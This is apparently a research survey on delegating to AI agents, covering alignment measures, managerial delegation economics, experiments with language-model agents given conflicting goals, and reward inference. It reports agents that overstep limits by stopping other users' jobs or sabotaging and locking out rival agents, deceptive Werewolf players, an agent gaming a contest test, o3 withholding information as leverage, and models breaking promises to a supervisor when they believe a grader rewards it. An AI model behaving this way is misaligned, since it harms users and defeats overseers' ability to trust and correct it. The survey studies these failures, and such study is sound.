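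Agents can also be faithful, capable and fully cooperative, and still weigh their principals unequally. Suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first person values a morning slot at 10 and an afternoon slot at 0, while the second values the morning at 0 and the afternoon at 4. Each assistant ranks the slots as its principal does, but the first assistant's payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the second's from 0 to 4. The assistants maximise the sum of their own payoffs by choosing the afternoon, which is worth a total of 4 to the two people, when the morning would have been worth 10.

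Individual alignment does not depend on units, so it cannot detect this. Sourbut and colleagues can guarantee that the result is Pareto optimal in such cases, but guaranteeing the highest total as well requires the ratio Sᵢ/sᵢ to be the same for every pair. This is hard to check for AI agents because a program's choices reveal its preferences but not how strong they are compared with another program's.

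Small mistakes can compound too. An agent that gets 99% of what is available to it counts as highly capable, but another agent's mistake may leave almost nothing available. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any error rate above zero, there is a game whose equilibrium outcome is ideal but whose outcome is nearly the worst possible when every agent errs at that rate. Many games are less fragile. If every near-equilibrium is close to a true equilibrium, small mistakes cause only small losses.

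### Experiments with random games

To test how each measure affects the principals, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each setting they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each and averaged the principals' welfare over all the outcomes that fitted the agents' capabilities.

Welfare rose with each of the four measures. The researchers conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, and suggest this is because coordination is easy when there are few outcomes. One reason they give is that low collective alignment limits how well the principals can do even when everything else is ideal. Their other reason is that welfare rose more gradually as individual alignment increased, but this does not obviously support the conclusion. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures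 fixed at values from 0 to 1, but the bounds became looser in larger games and when those measures were fixed at low values.

A program listed the outcomes that a given level of capability allows in these games, without any AI agents playing them. The experiments therefore check how the measures relate to each other, not how real agents behave. The random payoffs may also differ from those in traffic or trade.

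Another experiment used 100 random games to test whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because every observed outcome is evidence about whether two parties' payoffs agree. Judging capability also requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which agents of fixed ability may never show. The method for estimating capability needs observations of the agents acting both alone and together, and even then it gives only an upper limit.

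### Choosing an agent with different goals

So far the agents' goals have been fixed. If principals can choose them, a faithful agent is not always the best choice. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, gives the example of a rival deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist does not start a price war. Once the rival has entered, a price war costs the monopolist more than accommodating the rival, so a manager who maximises profit would not fight. The rival expects this and enters. A manager who is known to enjoy a fight keeps the rival out, and the owner earns more.

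The same thing can happen between two established firms. Suppose each chooses how much to produce, the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response is to produce (12 − q₂)/2. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now the first owner pays its manager a bonus of z for every unit produced. The manager's best response rises to (12 + z − q₂)/2, and the new equilibrium is

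q₁ = 4 + 2z/3 and q₂ = 4 − z/3

The second firm cuts its output because it expects the first to produce more. The first owner's profit before paying the manager is (4 + 2z/3)(4 − z/3), which is highest at z = 3. The bonus need not cost the owner anything extra, because the owner can lower the manager's fixed salary to offset it.

| Who rewards output | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
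| Neither owner | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| First owner only | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| Both owners | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |

If the second owner also chooses the best bonus, both settle on a bonus of 2.4 and each earns 11.52. An owner who went back to a faithful manager alone would earn only 10.24, so neither does. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma over which agents to send. Customers benefit, though, because the price falls from 4 to 2.4.

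This depends on the rival knowing about the bonus and believing that it will last. Once the second firm has cut its output to 3, the first owner would like to secretly tell the manager to maximise profit instead. The manager would then produce 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that expected this would not cut its output. Fershtman and Judd (1987) therefore assume in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that each manager knows the other's incentives, and point out that every owner wants these incentives to be known.

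They also show that the effect reverses when firms selling different products compete on price. Each owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will raise its prices in response. Suppose each firm sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With faithful managers, both firms charge 4 and earn 32. If each owner instead penalises sales by the amount that is best given the other's choice, about 0.55 per unit, both firms charge 4.36 and earn 33.3. Both owners therefore gain from having unfaithful managers, while their customers pay more.

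Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, question how far the standard result applies to human managers, who usually bargain over their pay instead of accepting whatever the owner offers. When managers bargain, owners may do better without such bonuses. An AI agent does not negotiate its reward function, so the standard result may apply better to AI agents than to people.

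### Misleading one's own agent

A user can change an AI agent's goal by misreporting their own situation. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that learn by playing repeatedly against each other, each using what its user has told it. One of its examples is the same duopoly on a smaller scale, with a production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both users report this cost truthfully, each earns 1/36. If only one of them reports 3/8 instead, that user earns 1/32. If both choose their reports strategically, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. Multiplying these profits by 576 gives the 16, 18 and 11.52 in the example above.

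The rival does not need to know about the false report, because its agent learns from the larger output it faces. But users in this model cannot report a cost below zero, so a firm whose true cost is zero could not underreport it and would need something like Vickers's bonus.

In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both users do better when they report strategically than when they report honestly. One player has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other does, but would prefer to commit to a different action if the other player responded to it. A false report makes that commitment possible. Such a commitment would not help in the donation game, where the other agent withholds whatever the first does. In games like matching pennies, a user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but when both misreport, they get exactly what they would have got by being honest.

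*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general condition for honesty to be optimal. If the other agents' behaviour is held fixed, the most a user can gain by misreporting is the difference between the payoff the agent gets them after an honest report and the best payoff it could get them after any report. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when an honest report already gets the user that best payoff. This result depends on holding the other agents' behaviour fixed. In the duopoly, each firm's agent already responds as well as it can to the other's output, and a false report benefits the firm only because it changes that output.

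In one of Dube's examples, an agent in an auction bids the value its user reports. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the user and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest user gains nothing by winning, while one who reports 5 wins half the time and gains 2.5 on average. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, honesty is best. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite for agents that learn how to bid, so whether a user benefits from lying depends on the agent as well as on the auction.

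Safety rules can also create a reason to lie. Suppose a cautious agent never bids more than 40% of the reported value. In the first auction, it would bid 4 for an honest user, although the best bid is 5. The user can get a bid of 5 by reporting a value of 12.5 instead of 10. Dube proves that honesty is not the best policy whenever a rule changes what an agent does after an honest report but leaves the user's best result within reach. When Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, users of every model could gain by exaggerating. The test does not show that the models' existing safety training has the same effect.

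### Other uses of delegation models

Principals can influence a game without changing their agents' goals. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* by Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), two firms each use a pricing algorithm that follows the gradient of that firm's profit, and each firm chooses only how fast its algorithm learns. The algorithms play a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low price. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and its rival loses 3.

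Both algorithms always end up at the low price, but the firms also care about the profits they make before then. A firm gains 1 by switching to the low price if its rival charges the high price, and 2 if its rival charges the low price. So if one algorithm cuts its price sooner, the other has more to gain by following and speeds up too. When both start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a learning rate of about 0.91. Slower learning keeps prices high for longer, without any agreement between the firms.

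This happens only when undercutting a low price gains more than undercutting a high one. The donation game does not meet this condition, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that each principal in such a game always prefers an agent that learns faster. Both agents would therefore learn to stop giving as quickly as their designers could make them.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) treats loyalty in language-model agents mainly as controlling information. An agent negotiating with a supplier has to reveal something to reach a deal, but an honest and helpful answer to the supplier may weaken its principal's position. In the paper, agents are trained to protect their principals in such exchanges. This improves control in the sense of Sourbut and colleagues, but not necessarily cooperation.

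*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines whether a person should delegate to an AI when unsure of its alignment, accuracy and reach. It assumes that imperfect alignment can be sufficient. In the duopoly, the decision also depends on how other agents will respond to the person's agent.

People may also choose differently when they delegate than when they act for themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people in behavioural experiments made fairer offers when they bargained through a programmed agent, and that delegation also increased cooperation in public goods games. According to the review, this happens because programming an agent commits people to a plan, so they can't react emotionally to what others do during the game.

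## Experiments with language-model agents given conflicting objectives

Agents trained in small simulated worlds learn from the reward itself, so it directly shapes their behaviour. In most experiments with language models, the objective is an instruction in a prompt, and the model may not pursue it. Researchers therefore have to infer the model's actual objective from its behaviour.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, express the difference with a weight λ. Suppose a group is meant to maximise Fₙ, but some of its members form a coalition with its own goal F_c. A member then acts on

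(1 − λ)Fₙ + λF_c

The specified λ is the weight that the prompt asks for, and the empirical λ is the weight that fits the agent's messages and choices. The empirical λ can be higher or lower than the specified λ. Some models agreed in their messages to favour the coalition but then often made ordinary choices.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models an agent's payoff as its own reward, plus the other agents' rewards multiplied by a weight, minus a penalty for straying from the group's average action. When the agents were in identical positions, the weight tended towards 1, so they came close to maximising the group's total reward. Very unequal agents did not reach the best total.

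### Raising the conflict in steps

The self-interest level predicts that agents will switch from withholding to giving at a definite point. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested a prediction of this kind. An agent can answer a question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pay a cost k to look up a hidden danger that threatens another agent. In the main test, the other agent follows a script, so looking up the danger always leads to team success and answering the question never does. Team success is worth 1, of which the agent receives a share α. Helping therefore changes its own payoff by

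α − 0.35 − k

With k = 0.10, an agent maximising its own payoff should help only if its share is above 0.45. Helping raises the two agents' combined payoff at any share, as long as k is below 0.65.

Malenfant varied the share and the cost in small steps and recorded 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they helped just below, at and just above that point.

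| Model | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping makes no difference | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every setting. Fable helped in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. Opus helped in 46% of such cases, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger than when it was 0.05. Both models always identified the option with the higher payoff when asked, so neither had misunderstood the payoffs. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

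Fable was much less generous when both agents played freely. It looked up the danger 56% of the time when there was no penalty for looking, 6% of the time when the penalty k was 0.15, and never when k was 0.40. Its team did not succeed at any penalty tested. A weight on others' rewards inferred from the scripted game would therefore have poorly predicted its behaviour in the full game.

Team success can also be a misleading sign of cooperation. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the success rate of Muse's teams from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which an agent looked up the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompt let agents succeed without helping each other by relying on a pattern in the game, where the dangerous option always looked the most valuable. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, the success rate fell to zero.

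Some responses to conflict have no sharp threshold. In the advice experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, for example, messages gradually became less informative as the adviser's bias rose.

Stronger wording doesn't always produce a stronger effect. Nakamura and colleagues had six agents divide up software jobs, and gave two of them a series of prompts ranging from the ordinary shared task to instructions urging them to manipulate the others for the benefit of their two-agent coalition. A plain request to maximise the coalition's reward gave the two a larger advantage than the more aggressive instructions did.

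### One player with a different goal

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed the objective of one player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Two werewolves secretly remove a player each night, and six villagers try to identify them and vote them out by day. One villager, the Seer, can learn another player's role each night. Another, the Doctor, can protect one player. The other four villagers have no special powers.

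The chosen player had one of three objectives:

- benevolent: help its own team win, as usual
- individualistic: stay alive, whichever team wins
- malevolent: help the other team win

Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini played 30 games for each role and objective. When all players were benevolent, the villagers won about 71% of games.

An individualistic villager lowered this by 14 percentage points on average, and the largest fall was 37 points, with an individualistic Doctor. The fall was statistically significant in only 1 of the 12 combinations of model and village role. The individualistic players did not survive significantly more often.

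A malevolent villager lowered the win rate significantly in all 12 combinations. Some of this drop would occur even without deception, because a malevolent villager turns a game of six against two into one of five against three. But private information seems to have increased the damage. With Qwen, a malevolent villager without special powers reduced the win rate from 70% to 33%, while a malevolent Seer reduced it by as much as 57 points. The Seer could gain the others' trust with true reports and then accuse innocent players. With 30 games per setting, a measured win rate of 40% could reflect a true rate between 25% and 58%, so the ranking of the roles is less certain than the harm from malevolence.

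The researchers also estimated how often players shared useful information. The first two columns below show the share of statements in which the Seer or Doctor revealed its role or reported how it had used its power. The last column shows the range across the four models in how often the Doctor protected itself.

| Objective | Seer's informative statements | Doctor's informative statements | Doctor protects itself |
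|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 53% | 44% | 6–15% |
| Individualistic | 37% | 34% | 24–70% |
| Malevolent | 45% | 42% | 16–60% |

These figures include false claims, which helps explain why malevolent players appear more informative than individualistic ones. Fauchard and colleagues compared the players' private reasoning, secret votes and public statements, but did not measure how often they lied. The reasoning differed clearly between objectives and malevolent players voted differently, but the public statements looked much the same.

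Twice a day, the researchers asked the other players whether anyone had a goal that didn't fit their role. More than 90% of the answers were no. The players had little evidence, since votes were secret and the game never revealed the roles of players who had been removed.

Agents are better at identifying a misaligned partner when they can see its actions. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had four agents make soup together in a simulated kitchen. One had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It either broke its promises, took over other agents' jobs, or put ingredients in places that slowed the team down later. For each kind of misbehaviour, teammates identified the responsible agent in at least 88% of games.

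Identifying the misaligned agent was often not enough to limit the damage. In games where teammates had identified it, teams made an average of 5.9 soups with the agent that broke promises, 6.2 with the one that took over jobs, and only 4.7 with the one that misplaced ingredients. Telling agents to look harder for whoever was causing problems helped against the agent that misplaced ingredients, but it cut output by 37.5% when no agent was misaligned.

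### A coalition in a hospital

A coalition has more ways to affect the result than a single agent, but its goal may not conflict with the group's. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, agents running hospital departments schedule patients, and another agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. The group earns 1,000 for each patient who completes treatment, minus the number of hours taken. It loses 500 for each treatment step left unscheduled and 300 each time supplies run out. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage hospitals to share supplies instead of hoarding them.

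The researchers gave coalitions three different objectives. Overall regret in the table is the whole group's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the models tested.

| Coalition's objective | Overall regret, with provisioner | Overall regret, departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Raise its own reward without lowering the total | 0.04–0.09 | Near normal |
| Raise its own reward, whatever happens to the total | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
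| Lower the total, even at its own expense | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

With the provisioner in the coalition, the first two objectives left overall regret at about its normal level. The coalition also did well for itself, with a regret of 0.02–0.08. A coalition's regret is how much more its members could have earned on average by changing only their own choices. A coalition of departments with the first objective had a regret of 0.20–0.32, because it could do less to improve its own position.

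The second and third objectives both have a specified λ of 1, since neither gives any weight to the group's goal. Yet only the third did much harm when the provisioner was involved, probably because a coalition maximising its own reward still gains from treating patients, which also raises the total. The harm from a separate goal therefore depends on λ, but also on how far that goal conflicts with the group's and what the coalition controls. The experiment used only five random versions of the task, so small differences between the figures may be due to chance.

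### When help costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents that all have the same instruction, to maximise the group's revenue. The agents are ten copies of a model, and they hold different pieces of information. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task is worth $10,000 and needs four pieces. Agents can ask for and send as many pieces as they like over 20 rounds. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy.

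In the donation game's terms, the cost of giving is zero, so helping is the better choice for an agent that puts any positive weight on others' payoffs. An agent whose only objective was its own revenue would neither gain nor lose by answering a particular request.

A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished work immediately completes about 204 tasks. The eight models, all from 2025, completed between 6% and 79% of that number. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. If a program does all the asking, the remaining losses should come mainly from agents not sending what others need. If a program does all the answering, the losses should come from agents asking badly or not submitting finished work.

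The table gives the results as percentages of the program's 204 tasks. The last two columns, calculated from the reported changes in performance, show the effects of two remedies. One was an instruction spelling out the three steps of asking, sending and submitting, and the other was a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent.

| Model | Normal | Asking automated | Answering automated | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sending |
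|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness to share information. It reached 95% when a program did the answering but 15% when a program did the asking, and the bonus nearly tripled its normal score. Its private reasoning fits this explanation, since about 39% of its recorded thoughts involved withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent information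 readily but was bad at asking for it or finishing its own tasks.

Other results are harder to explain. In normal games, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests automatically. If it had been unwilling to help, automating the requests should not have lowered its score so much. The larger number of requests, or their automation, may have changed its behaviour. GPT-5-mini also looks unwilling by this test, but spelling out the steps helped it more than paying it did. Some apparent unwillingness may therefore be uncertainty about what "maximise the group's revenue" requires.

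Yadav and colleagues also tried hiding public messages, the other agents' earnings, and each agent's record of its own thoughts. This raised GPT-5-mini's score by about half but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and score was 0.16, which is too weak to establish a relationship in either direction, so the evidence does not support the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less.

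### Separating conflict from other causes

In the Werewolf and hospital experiments, the researchers changed the agents' objectives and compared the results with those of an unchanged group, so they can attribute the extra losses to the assigned difference in objectives. But Yadav and colleagues found equally severe failures when they had assigned no such difference.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether agents would favour each other without being told to. They gave two agents with ordinary instructions a private way to communicate. The pair's advantage over the other agents rose in 11 of 19 models, but chance alone would produce a rise in about half the models, so this is weak evidence that the pairs had acquired a goal of their own.

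When agents act for different people, conflict and poor coordination can occur together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tried to measure how much performance drops with separate agents. They gave the same set of users' requests either to one coordinator or to a team with one agent per user, so the users' interests conflicted equally in both cases. The scores below are for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. They show the percentage of the best possible value for the first two tasks and the percentage of successful bookings for the clinic.

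| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 |
| Queue for a software release | 92, 93 | 81, 78 |
| Clinic's appointments | 84, 74 | 71, 65 |

In a fourth task, groups placed a shared food order or made a joint booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the team did.

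The remedies suggest that much of the loss had little to do with the users' different interests. In the clinic, agents often sent urgent patients elsewhere or booked them for a later day. When every agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, success rose to 95% and 92%, well above the coordinator's figures. In the shared orders, agents often paid before a message about the special request reached them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 46% of them without any changes and in 73% when they had to read their messages before paying.

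Some agents also showed signs of real conflict. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Yet episodes with such interference usually achieved a higher total value than episodes of the same scenario without it. Interference could hurt individual users while freeing resources for more valuable work. Another problem was that many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With four users, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted, but with sixteen, only 10% did.

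More information also helps less reliably when agents' interests conflict. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much agents knew about one another in six games. More information generally raised welfare in the three games where individual and group interests broadly agreed, but it lowered welfare in the three where agents could gain by free-riding or overusing a shared resource. In one public goods game, the group did best when agents knew nothing about one another.

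Anthropic gave three copies of a model directly conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

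In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see whose version performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. When it won, the others accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked them to do.

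## Whether an agent's goals can be inferred and written as a reward function

In every model so far, each party has a reward function. But nobody can observe a person's reward function directly, and the reward function that designers use to train an AI may not describe what the AI pursues afterwards. Some preferences may be impossible to write as a reward function.

### One choice, two explanations

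Suppose a player of the donation game withholds. The player may count only their own payoff, which giving would lower by 1, and have chosen correctly. Or the player may count the sum of both payoffs but have misread the rules and think a gift brings the other player only 0.5. Giving would then seem to change the sum by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so this player withholds too. An assistant acting for the player needs to know which explanation is right. If it assumes the first and withholds when the second is true, the sum the player cares about is 2 lower than if it had given.

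If a player starts giving after the rules are explained, this shows that they were making a mistake before only if we assume that people choose better when they know more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because this is true even if we know what they would do in every situation.

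Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help to identify a person's goals either. If their behaviour fits wanting R and planning sensibly, it also fits wanting the opposite of R and choosing the actions that achieve it least, which takes only slightly longer to describe. Some useless explanations are shorter than any realistic one, such as that the person has no biases and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, so their argument depends somewhat on the choice of programming language.

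They conclude that an observer must assume something about what people value or what mistakes they make. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem therefore rules out inferring goals from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with a good model of people. The practical difficulty is building a model that is good enough.

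### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

An observer who is wrong about a person's options can infer the opposite of what that person wants. Suppose a shopper who wants the cheapest jar notices only those at £3 and £4, and takes the £3 one. A robot that thinks the shopper was choosing among jars at £1, £2 and £3 will conclude that the shopper likes paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar shopper, who seems to value flashy packaging only because they couldn't properly assess the cheaper package.

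An observer who misjudges how far ahead a person looks can also infer the wrong rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person heads for one reward because another is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes the person plans ahead, with some random errors, will conclude that the first reward must be nearly as good as the second, or better. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person made the inferred rewards far less accurate than any particular kind of irrationality that the observer knew about.

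Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance to work out exactly how much error is tolerable. They studied standard models in which people are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The inferred reward function is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one only if the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward function within ε of their own. A bias is therefore harmless if it affects behavior in the same way as a slight change in preferences would. Many small errors don't meet this condition. The table shows how far apart the inferred and true reward functions can be, on a scale from 0 to 1.

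| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Distance in the worst case |
|---|---|
| How random the person's choices are | 0 |
| The person's discount | At least 0.5 |
| How actions affect the environment | At least 0.5 |
| How often the person takes each action | As close to 1 as one likes |

If a human values options A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and an AI values them at 2, 0 and 1, the distance between their reward functions is 0.5.

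Misjudging the randomness in the person's choices does no harm because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. Misjudging the discount matters because potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies only under the discount it was designed for. If the person's discount is γ₁ and the observer assumes γ₂, shaping that cancels out under γ₁ leaves an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at every step under γ₂. However close the two discounts are, Φ can be large enough for this extra term to outweigh the rest of the reward.

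The result in the last row of the table is less serious than it looks. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more A is worth to them. If d is 0.01, they choose A 50.25% of the time, and if d is −0.01, they choose it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, but the person loses only 0.01 in value if they get the wrong option. STARC distances ignore scale, so this reversal counts as much as the reversal of a strong preference.

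These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid them, as long as the true one isn't ruled out. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors if an adversary chooses them. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that this result uses L₂ distance to measure the error, which can be small between opposite reward functions, and that it often relies on a condition that may not hold in typical cases. So a better model of people should usually improve the inference, and Skalse and Abate report that experiments have found this, but there is no general guarantee.

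### Watching someone who is still learning

People also change their behaviour as they find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommender system whose user is still discovering which films they enjoy. The observer in the paper's model sees the learner's choices but not the rewards.

If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, it can do well by assuming that the learner's last choice is best. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit on the observer's total regret is then at most 1 higher than the limit on the learner's. But the observer may never learn anything else about the rewards. A learner that always picks the first option might value only that option or value all of them equally, and the observer can't tell which from its choices. In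 the A, B, C example, the observer could learn that A is best but not what to offer when A is unavailable.

A learner that keeps making mistakes can reveal more, if costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Suppose it comes to choose each option with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how careful the learner is. Then

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × log(frequency of a / frequency of b)

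With β = 1, someone who chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% values A 0.69 more than B, and B 1.10 more than C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that estimates made this way become accurate even though the early choices reflected mistaken beliefs. If the learner's average error falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, the observer's error falls almost as fast, provided the learner doesn't choose any option too rarely.

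An imperfect chooser's preferences are easier to infer than a perfect one's, because someone who always takes their favourite option gives no sign of how they would rank the rest. This result depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula, but real people's mistakes often don't follow it.

### Trained on one reward, pursuing another

An AI's designers know which reward function they trained it on, but the AI may learn to pursue something else that happened to go along with reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for an AI that keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal.

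In their main example, from the AI company DeepMind, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a guide that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still steered skilfully round obstacles, but it followed the new guide and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe that its rewards were negative. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill and not a change of goal.

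The reward function had no flaw. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the guide" called for the same actions whenever a guide was present in training, much as the Mirage reward function matched the true one everywhere the expert went. Measuring the distance between the human's reward function and the one used in training could not have revealed the problem, because the two could be identical.

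More varied training can help. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned reward by collecting apples and lost reward if monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time almost always had monsters around. When tested for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time had met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained for 200. But designers can't anticipate everything that might change after training.

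A reward function can still describe these agents. A reward for following the guide predicts what the first agent did, so the results about an AI that optimises the wrong reward apply to it. But an agent's goal need not be the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues count as a goal any task that an agent's behaviour accomplishes well in a given setting, so the same agent can have different goals in different settings. They do not claim that the agent represents a goal internally. They designed many of their examples to show goals that differ from the training reward, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such goals are.

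### Siding with the grader

A language model's training usually relies on a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to score highly behaves just like one that tries to please users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

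A model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test, so the researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

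grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model tends to favor the grader. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early tests, models given documents about only one party's preference responded as if the others shared it.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. They used three features of coding style and set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, as well as users. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training in all three comparisons. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed in the other two.

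A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
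|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Testing them only under that belief would have made the late version look better aligned.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tests models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the grader gap against users from 29 to 83 percentage points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0 to 7 for Kimi K2.5.

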